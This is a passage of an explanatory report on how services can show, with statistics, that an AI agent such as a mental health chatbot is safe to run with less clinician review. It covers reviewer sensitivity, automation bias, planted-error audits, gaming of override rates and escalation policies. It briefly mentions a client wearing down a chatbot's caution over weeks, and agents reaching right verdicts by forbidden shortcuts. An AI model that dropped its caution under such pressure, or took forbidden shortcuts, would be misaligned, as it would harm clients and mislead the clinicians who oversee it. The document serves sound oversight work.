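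Relying on simulation also means assuming that the agent behaves the same way with real clients. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026) calls this the transport assumption and stresses that the test itself doesn't check it. The paper studies whether an AI agent could complete a dangerous multi-step task, using tests that start the agent from a prepared state at each step. Suppose the task has four steps and the agent fails all ten attempts at each. If every failure in real use sends the agent back to the beginning, these results show, with 97.5% confidence, that it has at most a 1% chance of completing the task in 169 attempts. If the agent keeps its progress after a failure, the same results support that claim for only 10 attempts. Similarly, a simulation that starts in the middle of a crisis is weak evidence of how a chatbot would respond to a client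 who has spent three weeks persuading it to drop its caution, if it remembers those weeks.

Adversarial testing, in which people deliberately try to make the agent fail, is better at finding failures than at estimating how often they occur. Zhao illustrates this with a study of nine large IBM programs, in which about a third of the faults were each likely to cause a failure only once in about 5,000 years of use. Fixing 100 of those faults would prevent one failure every 50 years, whereas fixing one that causes a failure every five years would prevent ten times as many. Similarly, the 12.9% failure rate that Schmidgall and colleagues measured on deliberately difficult psychiatric interviews doesn't estimate the rate among ordinary patients. When an attack succeeds, the service knows that the failure is possible and can fix it before any client encounters it. Failed attacks are much weaker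 evidence that the agent is safe, because the testers may not have thought of what a real client would say.

Near misses are failures that could have caused harm but didn't, and they are much more common than the harm itself. Showing directly that serious injuries occur in fewer than 1 in 100,000 conversations would take about 300,000 conversations without one. The experts estimated earlier that one failure in 50 would lead to a serious injury, so the same limit can be met by showing that failures occur in fewer than 1 in 2,000 conversations, which takes only about 6,000 conversations without a failure. If one failure in 10 actually leads to an injury, the same result allows an injury rate five times as high. Near misses also provide no information about harm that occurs without a milder version first.

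### Checking the record more than once

The calculations so far assume that the service fixes the number of cases in advance and checks the result once, but managers usually check sooner. Suppose the limit is 2% and the service checks after 250, 500, 750 and 1,000 cases, allowing at most 1, 4, 8 and 12 total disagreements, respectively. An agent with a true rate of exactly 2% has at most a 4% chance of passing any single check, but about a 9% chance of passing at least one. More frequent checks increase that chance further.

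Starting again after a bad result is worse. If 149 cases without a disagreement are enough for a 2% limit, a service might restart the count after every disagreement until it gets 149 in a row. An agent with a true disagreement rate of 3% would pass after about 3,100 cases on average, without improving at all. Restarting is legitimate if the developer has really changed the agent, but the service should still publish how many attempts it took. Picking the best of many release rules on the same data also makes false passes more likely.

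Sequential tests allow for repeated checks. One of the oldest keeps a running score that compares two possible values of the true disagreement rate, such as 1% and 2%. Each agreement adds ln(0.99 / 0.98), or about 0.0102, and each disagreement subtracts ln 2, or about 0.69. The agent passes once the score reaches ln 20, or about 3. An agent with a true rate of 2% or more has at most a 5% chance of ever passing, no matter how often anyone checks the score.

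Under this test, an agent with no disagreements passes after 296 cases, and each disagreement adds about 68 agreements to the requirement. With 4 disagreements, it would need about 570 cases, compared with about 460 in a test that checks the results only once. The extra cases allow the service to check the results whenever it likes.

Usama and Qadir (2026), in *Where Did the Update Go?*, use a more flexible method, which gives an upper bound that remains valid at every moment. With no failures after t cases, their formula reduces to

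upper bound = 1 − (0.05 / (t + 1))^(1/t).

It takes about 450 clean cases to bring this below 2%, three times as many as in a test with a single look. In return, the service doesn't have to choose a limit or a stopping point before it starts. Since the panel should already have set the limit, the running score is usually the better choice.

### Many conversations with the same client

The binomial model also assumes that cases are independent. Conversations with the same client aren't, because a client whose way of hinting at danger confuses the agent once will probably confuse it again. Zhao warns that 2,000 dependent tests can contain far less information than 2,000 independent ones. A standard correction is

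effective number of cases = n / (1 + (m − 1)ρ),

where m is the number of conversations per client and ρ measures how alike one client's conversations are, from 0 (no more than those of different clients) to 1 (identical outcomes).

If 50 clients have 20 conversations each and ρ, the correlation between outcomes for the same client, is 0.1, the 1,000 conversations provide about as much information as 345 independent ones. A record with no failures then rules out failure rates above about 0.9%, compared with 0.3% if all 1,000 were independent. If ρ is 1, they provide only as much information as 50 independent conversations, and the bound is about 6%. The correction is rough when failures are rare, because ρ can't be estimated reliably from a handful of failures. A cautious service could analyse one randomly chosen conversation per client, or count clients instead of conversations.

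Chatrath and colleagues' rule is that the unit of analysis should match the claim. A claim about future patients needs a sample of patients, and a claim about future clinics needs several clinics. They also don't count repeated runs of the same case as new cases. Running the agent 100 times on each of 10 simulated crises would show how consistent it is on those 10, but very little about how it would handle a different crisis.

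### Why a changed model restarts the count

A confidence bound applies to the version of the agent that produced the record. The true rate may change after an update, and the size of the update does not reliably predict by how much. Usama and Qadir trained language models on narrow changes, such as medical knowledge or a new policy, and compared the old and new versions on multiple-choice questions. With a common, inexpensive training method, only 7–36% of the answers that changed were on the intended topic. One medical update changed 9.9% of the answers to non-medical questions but raised accuracy on them by 1.1 percentage points, so an operator monitoring only overall accuracy would have judged the update harmless.

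*When benchmark inferences do not compose* (2026) says that after a change, a service can often reuse its task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of the workflow, but needs new evidence about the outputs of a materially changed model. It also recommends re-examining the relevant evidence after a prompt is revised or a new type of request is introduced. According to *Reusing Statistical Guarantees Under Change* (2026), a service can use an existing confidence bound to check a new limit, but a new measure needs either a proven link to the old one or fresh evidence. For example, if the panel relaxes its limit from 2% to 4%, the bound of 3.6% from the 250 cases still applies. If the panel redefines what counts as a disagreement, someone has to review the cases again.

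Usama and Qadir also propose a check for small updates that needs no expert labels. Before training, the developer declares which inputs the update should affect. The service then runs both versions on the same traffic and counts how often they differ on all other inputs. When the developer had trained the new version to preserve the old one's other decisions, a few hundred to a few thousand inputs were enough to show that fewer than 5% of those decisions had changed. An agent that approves or refuses prescription renewals might be able to use this check, but a therapy chatbot probably couldn't. In open-ended chat, none of the updates passed, and processing requests in different groups changed the substance of 11–21% of an unchanged model's replies.

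Without such a check, frequent updates limit how low a failure rate a service can demonstrate by counting failures. With 100,000 conversations a year and a new model every month, each version handles about 8,300 conversations. Even if clinicians reviewed all of them and found no failures, they could rule out only failure rates above about 1 in 2,800. To show a rate below 1 in 10,000, the service would have to keep the same version for nearly four months.

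## Checking that reviewers catch the errors

Even four years of records on one version would prove little if clinicians approved its replies without reading them. The calculations so far count only the failures that reviewers found, and that number depends on the reviewers as much as on the agent. If reviewers never change a good draft, then

observed override rate = true error rate × reviewer sensitivity,

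where reviewer sensitivity is the share of the agent's real errors that they catch. Suppose the agent makes errors in 5% of its drafts and clinicians catch 40% of them. They override 2% of drafts and agree with the other 98%, so the service reports a concordance rate of 98%. It would report the same rate for an agent that erred in 2% of drafts if the clinicians caught every error. The first agent's clients already receive errors in 3% of replies, and without review they would receive them in 5%. For the second agent, the figures are 0% and 2%.

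A record with no overrides is even harder to interpret. *Catching One in Five* (2026) examines an AI judge that recognised only about a fifth of the defect patterns in a commercial agent's conversations. By the paper's rough calculation, if such a judge flags 10% of replies, between 29% and 56% may be defective. If it flags none, nobody can put a limit on the true defect rate without independent data. Human reviewers can have the same weakness, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed systems, 74% of which relied mainly on human evaluation.

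### Why reviewers miss errors

Engineers and psychologists studied this problem long before language models existed. In 1983 Lisanne Bainbridge described how automation removes the ordinary work that keeps operators able to handle abnormal conditions, as Gan and Gan (2026) recount in *Maintaining Human Verification Capacity under Automation*. Aviation researchers first described automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation and disregard evidence against it. By 2010 researchers knew that experts have this bias too and that training and instructions had not prevented it.

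Reviewers' skills can also fade. After several centres introduced AI to help detect growths during colonoscopies, doctors working without it found an adenoma in 22.4% of procedures, down from 28.4% before. The study was observational, so changes in effort or in the patients may explain part of the drop.

Rare errors dull reviewers' attention, as Scult and colleagues argue, and also make careful reading seem a waste of time. In *Counting the Bandages*, Lijo (2026) models a reviewer who reads each draft only for as long as the expected benefit justifies. In one example, finding an error takes 5 minutes on average, fixing it takes 10, and missing it takes up 600 minutes of someone's time later. Checking is then worthwhile only if the agent errs in more than 5 / (600 − 10), or about 0.85%, of drafts. Above that threshold, the reviewer checks just enough that errors get through in about 0.85%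 of drafts, whatever the agent's error rate. The override rates and sensitivities below follow from that result.

| True error rate | Drafts sent with an error | Override rate | Reviewer sensitivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.85% | 4.15% | 83% |
| 2% | 0.85% | 1.15% | 58% |
| 1% | 0.85% | 0.15% | 15% |

When an agent's error rate falls from 5% to 1%, its override rate falls by a factor of more than 25, and clients still receive as many errors as before. Real reviewers don't calculate like this, and Lijo tested the idea only on an AI reviewer. When told that the drafting model's error rate was a tenth of its true value, the reviewer checked seven fewer of the nine figures in each brief. It let a wrong figure through in 22.5% of briefs, compared with none when given the true rate.

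Experiments on clinicians mostly test automation bias, and the effects are large. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes one in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms alongside suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right but only 45.5% when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 79.7% correctly when it was right and 19.8% when it was wrong.

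Training in AI doesn't seem to be enough to ensure that reviewers catch its errors. In a trial summarised by NEJM Clinician, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI diagnosed six fictitious cases and could consult ChatGPT. The researchers randomly assigned them to receive either error-free suggestions or ones with deliberate, clinically significant errors. About 70% consulted ChatGPT, and those who received the flawed suggestions did significantly worse.

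In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (Chanda, Wies and colleagues, 2026), 46 physicians answered dermatology questions, saw an AI's answers with their sources, and then answered again. Overall accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the AI was wrong, the physician kept the right answer in only 31 of 48 cases. Physicians kept it in 8 of the 23 cases where they thought a source supported the AI's wrong answer, and in 23 of the 25 where they saw no support.

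In another 44 of the paper's cases, the physician and the AI were both wrong at first, and none ended with a right answer. In total, physicians finished with the right answer in 31 of the 92 cases in which the AI was wrong, or about a third. This fraction only approximates reviewer sensitivity, because a physician can reject the AI's answer and still choose another wrong one, but it suggests that the 40% assumed in the opening example was not unreasonably pessimistic.

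Time pressure makes approval more attractive, because approving a draft takes seconds and fixing it can take minutes. Editing an AI's reply to a patient may take longer than writing one, according to Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* (2026), which describes an analysis of 146,000 online conversations between patients and primary care physicians. In *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies*, Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues (2026) warn that the volume of AI output forces reviewers to choose between rubber-stamping it and handing the review to more AI. People interviewed for *Looks Fine to Me* (2026) checked less when the stakes seemed low or time was short, and some chose not to evaluate low-priority work at all.

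Reviewers may also work for the company that gains from autonomy. This can bias even honest reviewers, because nearly every review includes borderline replies and each override delays the launch. In Lijo's example, a missed error wastes 600 minutes, but the lost time may be a client's or another clinic's. A reviewer who counted only 110 of those minutes would see no point in checking an agent that errs in 5% of drafts.

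Some evidence is more encouraging. *For the record*, a review of AI note-taking in healthcare, reports that human review cut the share of speech-recognition notes with clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. Errors were so common there that no reviewer could have assumed a note was fine. In *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a trial with real patients, software could not distinguish the notes of physicians who had a chatbot's help from those of physicians who didn't. This is good evidence that physicians weren't copying the chatbot's text wholesale, but they could write in their own style and still miss an error. Reviewers' sensitivity evidently depends on the task and the setting, so each service has to measure it for its own reviewers.

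### Planting errors to measure sensitivity

The most direct measurement is to plant known errors among the real drafts and count how many the reviewers catch. Weber and Taneja recommend periodic checks of this kind, and *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) suggests adding known-bad outputs and replays of near misses to the stream that people approve. For the mental health service, the procedure could be:

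1. Clinicians outside the product team write flawed drafts for each severity class, modelled on real failures and including omissions.
2. The software adds them to the ordinary queue, about one for every 200 real drafts. Reviewers know that this happens but not when.
3. The software never sends a planted draft. If a reviewer approves one, the client receives a version that another clinician has already checked.
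4. The service counts an error as caught only if the reviewer corrected that error. Changing the greeting above a missed suicidal statement is a miss.
5. Planted drafts stay out of the override rate, and the service reports sensitivity separately for each severity class.

Planting one error in every 200 drafts gives the service 100 planted errors from 20,000 drafts. Planting errors more often would produce results sooner, but it could also make reviewers more alert than usual. The measured sensitivity would then be too high for the months before planting began. The service should use the measured sensitivity to correct only the override rate from the same period.

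Planted errors also have to resemble real ones. Litvak (2026), in *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and gave the papers to several AI reviewers. The best reviewer caught 71 errors. Together they caught 93, and the seven they all missed were omissions. Human reviewers find omissions difficult too. Suppose clinicians catch 90% of wrong statements but only 20% of omissions. If 80% of the planted errors are wrong statements and the rest are omissions, the clinicians' measured sensitivity is 76%, but if half of the agent's real errors are omissions, their true sensitivity is 55%.

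Reviewers who know they are looking for errors may catch more than they would in routine work. *Agentic artificial intelligence in radiology workflow* describes a test with 200 radiology reports containing planted errors, in which senior radiologists caught 89.3% and other attending physicians and residents caught 80.0%. A test like this estimates how many errors reviewers are able to catch. Hiding errors in the ordinary queue gives an estimate of how many they catch in routine work. If that figure is much lower, the reviewers have the skill but lack the time or attention to use it.

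### Correcting the observed rate

Suppose clinicians override 200 of 10,000 drafts, a panel confirms that all 200 contained real errors, and clinicians catch 40 of 100 planted errors. The corrected error rate is

2% ÷ 0.40 = 5%.

The override rate and sensitivity are both estimates. Clinicians caught 40 of 100 planted errors, so true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 30% to 50%. To include this uncertainty in the result, the service can draw a plausible value for each, divide the override rate by the sensitivity, and repeat this many thousands of times. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) uses 200,000 draws in a similar correction. For this service, the middle 95% of results runs from 3.9% to 6.7%. If clinicians had caught 12 of only 30 planted errors, the range would be 3.4% to 8.4%.

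For rare failures, a simpler and more cautious method combines an upper bound on the rate of failures clinicians find with a lower bound on their sensitivity. In the running example, clinicians found 3 critical failures in 20,000 conversations. Suppose they also caught 75 of 100 planted ones. Using a 97.5% bound for each figure keeps the total chance of error at or below 5%. The rate of failures clinicians find could then be as high as 4.4 per 10,000 and their sensitivity as low as 65%, so the true rate could be as high as 6.7 per 10,000, more than three times the panel's limit of 2 per 10,000.

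A clean record needs the same correction. If reviewers catch 40% of errors and find none in 300 cases, that result rules out only error rates above about 2.5%, instead of 1%. Ruling out rates above 1% would take about 750 cases with no errors found.

If no panel has checked the overrides, some of them will be changes to good drafts. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply a standard correction from 1978 to AI judges. Applied to overrides, it becomes

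true error rate = (override rate − false override rate) ÷ (sensitivity − false override rate),

where the false override rate is the share of good drafts that reviewers change. If clinicians change 2 of 400 drafts known to be good, that rate is 0.5%, and the estimated error rate is 1.5 / 39.5, or 3.8%. But 2 in 400 is compatible with any false override rate from about 0.06% to 1.8%, which by itself moves the estimate anywhere from 4.9% down to 0.5%.

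The correction can even give impossible answers. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (2026), three of four corrected rates for one set of films came out below zero because the researchers estimated one of the judge's error rates from only three labelled examples. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) reports that the result becomes unstable when the denominator is small, which here means that reviewers treat good and bad drafts almost alike. Having a panel check the 200 overrides is usually a better use of time than testing reviewers on thousands of good drafts.

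None of this arithmetic corrects for unrealistic planted errors. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* points out that a larger calibration sample narrows the range, but the result still depends on the test cases behaving like the real ones.

### Blind double review

A service can also estimate reviewers' sensitivity from the agent's own errors. Two clinicians read the same drafts without seeing each other's decisions. If the first finds 40 real errors in 2,000 drafts, the second finds 50, and 20 of these are the same errors, then the first caught 20 of the second's 50, which suggests a sensitivity of 40%. The estimated total is therefore 40 / 0.40 = 100 errors, or 5% of drafts if each has at most one error. Together the clinicians found 70, so both missed about 30.

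This calculation, which ecologists also use to estimate animal populations from repeated trapping, assumes that the two reviewers miss errors independently. If the drafts also contain 50 omissions that neither clinician would ever notice, the true error rate is 7.5% and the first clinician's sensitivity is 27%. The estimate is therefore likely to be too favourable to the agent, and planted omissions are a useful check on it. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* (2026) makes the related point that using AI as a second reader for clinicians improves safety only if the two don't fail on the same cases for the same reasons.

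### Helping reviewers catch more

Measuring sensitivity doesn't improve it, and the remedies have mixed records. One remedy is to have reviewers record their own judgement before they see the agent's. Writing a full reply first would take as long as doing the work without the agent, but before the draft appears, a clinician could read the client's message and note whether it contains signs of danger. *Builder, Defender, Breaker* (2026) suggests tracking how many decisions have such a record and how often the reviewer and the machine disagree. But the physicians in Chanda and colleagues' study answered first and still abandoned 17 of their 48 right answers, so the main benefit may be letting the service see when reviewers change their minds. Asking people to think harder isn't reliable either. *Complementary Vulnerabilities* cites a trial in which "cognitive forcing", a technique meant to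 interrupt hasty diagnosis, failed to reduce medical students' errors.

Warnings on individual cases look more promising. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* randomised 72 physicians who assessed six cases with ChatGPT's recommendations available. The recommendations for three cases contained deliberate errors. One group also saw ChatGPT's general accuracy and a traffic-light signal for each case, based on ratings from three other AI models. That group's diagnostic reasoning scores were 7.6 percentage points higher (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). However, errors were far more common than in a service about to drop review, and a green light on a bad reply could make reviewers less careful.

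In *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026) designed an interface that stated a task's requirements and an agent's assumptions. People using it found errors faster and felt more confident, but they were not meaningfully more accurate. A service should therefore not treat reviewers' confidence as evidence of how well they detect errors.

*Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) argues that because reviewers tire, sending them more cases can eventually make a system less safe. This supports limiting caseloads. To find the limit, a service can have clinicians judge a set of past drafts with ample time, then give the same drafts to other reviewers at normal working speed and compare the results. It can repeat the test at several speeds and set the limit at the heaviest load at which reviewers still meet its target for sensitivity. Time spent per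 draft is also worth recording, but it doesn't show whether the reviewer read the draft.

To stay independent, reviewers should not report to the team that builds the agent, and their pay should not depend on the launch date. If the service can't afford to have outside reviewers check everything, it can send them a random sample of cases, with the same planted errors, and compare their results with the staff's. A large gap would be a reason to use only the outside reviewers' record when deciding on autonomy.

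### When a safe agent looks unready

Reviewers can also intervene too much. Suppose an agent errs in 0.5% of drafts, and clinicians catch 80% of those errors but also change 4% of the good drafts, so they override about 4.4% of all drafts. That is more than twice the rate in the opening example, although this agent makes a tenth as many errors.

Reviewers often change good drafts. *A scoping review of studies on secure messaging through patient portals* reports that in real-world pilots of AI-drafted replies to patients, clinicians needed to edit nearly every draft. The drafts were generally longer than the clinicians' own messages, so some of the edits may just have shortened them. Reviewers also differ in how cautious they are. When reviewers labelled the risk of 125 actions by AI agents for *Oversight Has a Capacity*, they agreed only moderately (kappa 0.52).

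If the service assigns drafts to reviewers at random, differences in taste and caution will lead to large differences in override rates. If one clinician changes 8% of drafts and another changes 1%, the difference must come from the clinicians or from chance, because their drafts are equally good on average. If the first clinician's extra overrides come from taste or caution, the panel will judge many of them unnecessary, and that clinician will also change more of the drafts known to be good.

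Telling cautious reviewers to intervene less is risky, because caution also catches errors. In a simulation by Gan and Gan, accepting false alarms on 20% of good work instead of 5% raised the share of errors that people detected from 21.5% to 50.6%, although their skill was unchanged. It is better to let reviewers intervene freely and have the panel remove unnecessary overrides from the count afterwards.

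### When the rate becomes a target

Once a launch or a bonus depends on a low override rate, people can lower it without improving the agent.

| What people do | How it shows in the data |
|---|---|
| Give the agent easier cases | The mix of cases changes, but the override rate for each type of case doesn't |
| Fix drafts without recording an override | Sent messages differ from approved drafts, and reviewers discard or regenerate more drafts |
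| Label substantive corrections as stylistic | The total number of edits stays level while the stylistic share rises |
| Discourage staff from stepping in | Overrides and catches of planted errors fall together, while later corrections and complaints rise |

An easier mix of cases can lower the override rate substantially even if the agent hasn't changed. Suppose clinicians override 6% of drafts in hard cases and 1% in easy ones. If 20% of cases are hard, the overall rate is 2%. If only 5% are hard, it falls to 1.25%. The service can correct for this by calculating the rate for each type of case and weighting the results by the mix the agent will handle when it works alone.

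Silent edits are not necessarily dishonest. A clinician in a hurry may find it quicker to delete the draft and type a new reply than to fill in an override form. Comparing every draft with the message the client received catches these edits without relying on anyone to report them.

According to *Builder, Defender, Breaker*, a reviewer who never overrides a machine with a known error rate above zero isn't really reviewing. The cause may be discouragement or inattention, which are hard to tell apart because both lead reviewers to approve bad drafts. The service can give the same reviewers similar drafts in an anonymous test that managers never see. If they catch 80% of the errors in the test but only 40% at work, they may be afraid to intervene at work, or they may have had more time in the test. Running the test at normal working speed helps rule out the second explanation.

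Catching planted errors can also become a target in itself. Reviewers may learn to recognise them, or a manager may reveal when they are coming. Reviewers would then catch more planted errors, but later corrections would stay level and blind double review would still find errors that the first reviewer had missed. Changing who writes the planted drafts and basing some on the agent's most recent failures makes them harder to recognise as planted.

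## Deciding which cases still go to a person

If a service can tell which replies are most likely to be wrong, clinicians can review those while the agent sends the rest. An oversight policy is the rule that decides which replies go to a clinician. The simplest kind estimates how likely each reply is to be right, releases those that reach a threshold and escalates the others. The service sets a reliability target, and the escalation rate is the share of replies that clinicians must handle to meet it.

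### Coverage, risk and the reviewers

*Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces the idea to C. K. Chow's 1970 work on when a classifier should reject a case instead of guessing. Researchers now call it selective prediction. In *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction*, Luo, Wu and colleagues (2026) describe it as a trade-off between coverage, the share of cases the model answers, and risk, the error rate among those answers. Raising the score threshold for answering reduces coverage. It also reduces risk if the score is informative, but with a useless score, the released answers would have the same error rate as the rest.

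What happens to the escalated cases matters too. Chatrath and colleagues include them in READY, their method for approving agents, by defining the reliability of the whole arrangement as

R = c × a + (1 − c) × a_h,

where c is the coverage, a is the share of released outputs that are right, and a_h is the share of escalated cases that are right after human review.

In this invented example, an agent errs in 5% of its drafts, and a score sorts the drafts into four bands.

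| Score | Share of drafts | Error rate | Errors per 1,000 drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highest | 50% | 1% | 5 |
| High | 30% | 3% | 9 |
| Low | 15% | 10% | 15 |
| Lowest | 5% | 42% | 21 |

Clinicians catch 60% of the errors in the drafts they review and never make a correct draft wrong. When they reviewed every draft, they missed 20 of the 50 errors per 1,000 drafts, so 98% of replies were correct. The service might therefore assume that a_h will stay at 98% when clinicians review only the low-scoring drafts.

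| Drafts that clinicians review | Escalation rate | R if a_h stays at 98% | Real a_h | Real R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 95.0% | – | 95.0% |
| Lowest band | 5% | 97.0% | 83.2% | 96.3% |
| Two lowest bands | 20% | 98.2% | 92.8% | 97.2% |
| All but the highest band | 50% | 98.5% | 96.4% | 97.7% |
| All | 100% | 98.0% | 98.0% | 98.0% |

For a target of 97%, the service would calculate that clinicians need to see 5% of drafts, when they need to see 20%. For a target of 98%, it would calculate 20%, when they need to see all of them. Clinicians miss more errors per draft because the score sends them the drafts with the most errors, not because they have become worse at reviewing. Chatrath and colleagues warn that a_h can change with the policy for this reason, so a service should measure it on the kind of cases it plans to escalate.

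### How READY approves a policy

READY separates choosing a policy from testing it:

1. Run the agent on representative cases and record its score and whether it was right.
2. Divide the cases at random into two sets.
3. On one set, find the cheapest policy that meets the target, preferably with a margin to spare.
4. Freeze that policy.
5. Apply it to the other set, and approve it only if the lower confidence bound on R meets the target.
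6. If it fails, don't adjust it and try again on the same cases. A changed policy needs new ones.

The second set is necessary because a threshold that looks best on one set of cases probably does so partly by luck. In Chatrath and colleagues' study, 46% of policies qualified when the threshold was chosen to meet the target exactly on the first set, and 95% qualified when it was chosen to exceed the target by five percentage points.

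The reviewers' success rate, a_h, may be unknown at this stage, so READY also calculates the lowest value at which the frozen policy would still qualify. The service can then compare that minimum with its reviewers' measured performance.

The procedure takes little work when a person takes over only after the agent has finished, because researchers can test many thresholds on the same saved results. A prescription renewal could work this way. In a therapy conversation, each handover affects the rest of the exchange, so the service would have to try each policy live or in simulation. READY allows for that, but the study didn't test it.

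### Two agents with nearly the same accuracy

The study used 750 cases from *CliniCARE-Bench* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a set of audit questions about real hospital records. One question is whether an intensive care patient developed acute kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan. An agent searches the record and the relevant guidelines, then answers yes or no, or reports that data are missing or that the evidence is medically ambiguous. It also states its confidence as a percentage, which served as the score.

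Chatrath and colleagues tested 16 agent systems. They chose thresholds on 375 cases, checked those thresholds on the other 375, and assumed that human reviewers would get 90% of escalated cases right. The table compares two systems at a reliability target of 76%.

| | Claude Sonnet 5 | GPT-5.4 |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy without review, first set | 72.5% | 72.8% |
| Chance that a right answer has higher confidence than a wrong one | 68% | 60% |
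| Cases sent to a person | 29.6% | 39.2% |
| Estimated reliability with review | 85.6% | 82.8% |
| Lower confidence bound | 82.6% | 79.7% |
| Lowest a_h at which the policy qualifies | 67.7% | 80.5% |

Both qualified, but GPT-5.4 needed about a third more human work. Its confidence was less informative, so reaching the target meant escalating more of its right answers along with the wrong ones. The two were almost equally accurate, so comparing accuracy alone would not have revealed this difference.

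The procedure selected an escalation rate of 29.6%, which isn't necessarily the lowest that would have worked. A policy that escalated only 12% of Sonnet 5's cases had a lower bound of 78.3% on the second set, also above the target. But nobody could have known that before seeing the test results.

Other systems had different problems. GLM-5.2 escalated only 10.9% of cases and had an estimated reliability of 76.2%, but the lower bound on that estimate was 72.5%, and even perfect reviewers could not have made that policy qualify. Gemini 3.1 Pro used only five confidence levels across all its cases, and no threshold short of full review met the target with the margin.

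The escalation rate also depends on what counts as a right answer. Agents sometimes reached the correct verdict by a forbidden shortcut, such as relying on an administrative code alone. When the researchers counted those cases as failures, the gap between the two models narrowed, with Sonnet 5 having to escalate 41.6% of cases and GPT-5.4 46.9%.

### What a 76% target means for clinical use

A policy that qualifies at 76% may still give wrong results in up to 24% of cases, or 2,400 per 10,000. The expert panel in the earlier example would tolerate 2 critical failures per 10,000 conversations. Chatrath and colleagues use 76% to compare systems and don't base it on what clinicians or patients would accept. The study provides good evidence that agents with similar accuracy can need very different amounts of review, but not that any of them is safe to treat patients. The task was to audit past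 care, where a wrong answer doesn't immediately change anyone's treatment.

Overall reliability can also look high when the error rate among unreviewed outputs is high, because the reviewers' assumed success raises the average. The figures in the table imply that about 16% of the verdicts Sonnet 5 would have released without review were wrong, as were about 22% of GPT-5.4's.

The assumption that reviewers get 90% of escalated cases right may be generous, since nobody reviewed those cases in the study. The study's accuracy figures for each type of verdict imply that both agents were right in about 55% of the cases they escalated. If reviewers never change a right verdict to a wrong one, they would have to correct about 29% of the wrong verdicts for Sonnet 5's policy to qualify and about 56% for GPT-5.4's. The physicians in Chanda and colleagues' dermatology study ended with the right answer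 in about a third of the cases where the AI was wrong. Reviewers like them would get about 70% of the escalated cases right, which is enough for Sonnet 5's policy but not for GPT-5.4's.

The reference answers are also imperfect. Three AI models produced nearly all of them, and two of those models, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, were also being tested. Clinicians who checked a sample agreed with the reference in 64 of 70 cases, but they read the models' reports, not the original records. On 25 cases that two clinicians judged separately, they agreed with each other 80% of the time. With that much disagreement, nobody could use these cases to show that an agent is right 99% of the time. All the records came from one medical centre, and the researchers deliberately balanced the types of case, so the error rates wouldn't apply to a hospital's ordinary mix of cases.

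### Testing release rules against expert judgements

READY limits errors across all cases, including those that people handle. *Principled Human-AI Collaboration in Agentic Workflows*, by Young Hyun Cho and Will Wei Sun, limits errors among only the released answers. This guarantee is better for a client whose reply nobody will check, because it doesn't let accurate human review of other cases offset errors in the released answers.

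Cho and Sun study a workflow in which one model writes an answer and a second model, the verifier, scores it and gives feedback. The first model then revises its answer, for up to ten rounds. A release rule sets a minimum score and a maximum number of rounds. If no answer reaches the minimum score within that many rounds, the case goes to an expert. With three possible minimum scores and ten possible round limits, there are 30 rules.

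To test the rules, the service runs the workflow on pilot cases and randomly assigns each case one of the three minimum scores. An expert judges the first answer that reaches that score. The judgement counts for every rule that uses the same minimum score and would have released the answer, so experts don't have to evaluate each rule separately.

For each rule, an exact binomial test then gives the probability of a record at least this good if the true error rate were exactly at the tolerance. Suppose the tolerance is 5% and experts find one error in 100 released answers. A rule with a true error rate of 5% would do at least that well about 3.7% of the time. If the service accepts a 10% risk of approving a bad rule, that looks like enough evidence to approve this one.

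A 10% cutoff would be enough for a single rule. But if all 30 rules were exactly at the tolerance and the tests were independent, close to 96% of services would approve at least one of them. Cho and Sun therefore divide the 10% among the rules, using the weighted Holm procedure. Rules that allow all ten rounds get larger shares because they can release the most answers, and each of them passes if its p-value is at or below about 1.1%. A rule with no errors in 100 still passes, with a p-value of 0.6%, but a rule with one error no longer does. The procedure tests the strongest results first. Each time it approves a rule, it divides that rule's share among the remaining rules, and it stops when one fails. The service then picks the approved rule that automates the most cases. If no rule is approved, experts keep handling every case.

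*Learn then Test* (2021) had already used exact binomial tests to decide when an image classifier should answer or abstain. Cho and Sun add a way to collect the expert judgements when the answers go through several rounds of revision.

A test of the method used 8,495 questions about financial reports and a tolerance of 5%. As the number of expert labels rose from 1,000 to 5,000, the average share of new questions that the AI could finish alone rose from 2.50% to 24.17%. The error rate among released answers stayed near 1.20%.

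The increase came from approving the same rule more often, not from a better workflow. That rule required a perfect score within ten rounds and automated 25% of questions. With 1,000 labels, the method approved it in only 3 of 30 repetitions and approved nothing in the other 27. With 5,000 labels, it chose the rule in nearly every repetition. At 24% automation, a service would need to handle about 20,000 further questions to save as much expert work as the 5,000 labels required, unless its experts were already reviewing the answers during supervised operation.

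Cho and Sun compared this with rules that use no expert labels and release an answer once the verifier has given high scores for three or five rounds in a row. With a required score of 0.90 or 0.95, these rules automated 76.9–86.9% of questions, but 5.72–8.17% of the released answers were wrong. With a required score of 1.00, they made no observed errors but automated at most 1.30% of questions.

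A verifier that misreads a table in one round can misread it again in the next, so repeated high scores add little evidence. The rule that the method usually chose also relies on a high score from the verifier, but its use was justified because experts' labels had shown how often high-scoring answers were wrong. The comparison is a little harsh on the simple rules, because one of them missed the tolerance by less than a percentage point while automating three times as much as the chosen rule, and the researchers didn't try calibrating it with expert labels.

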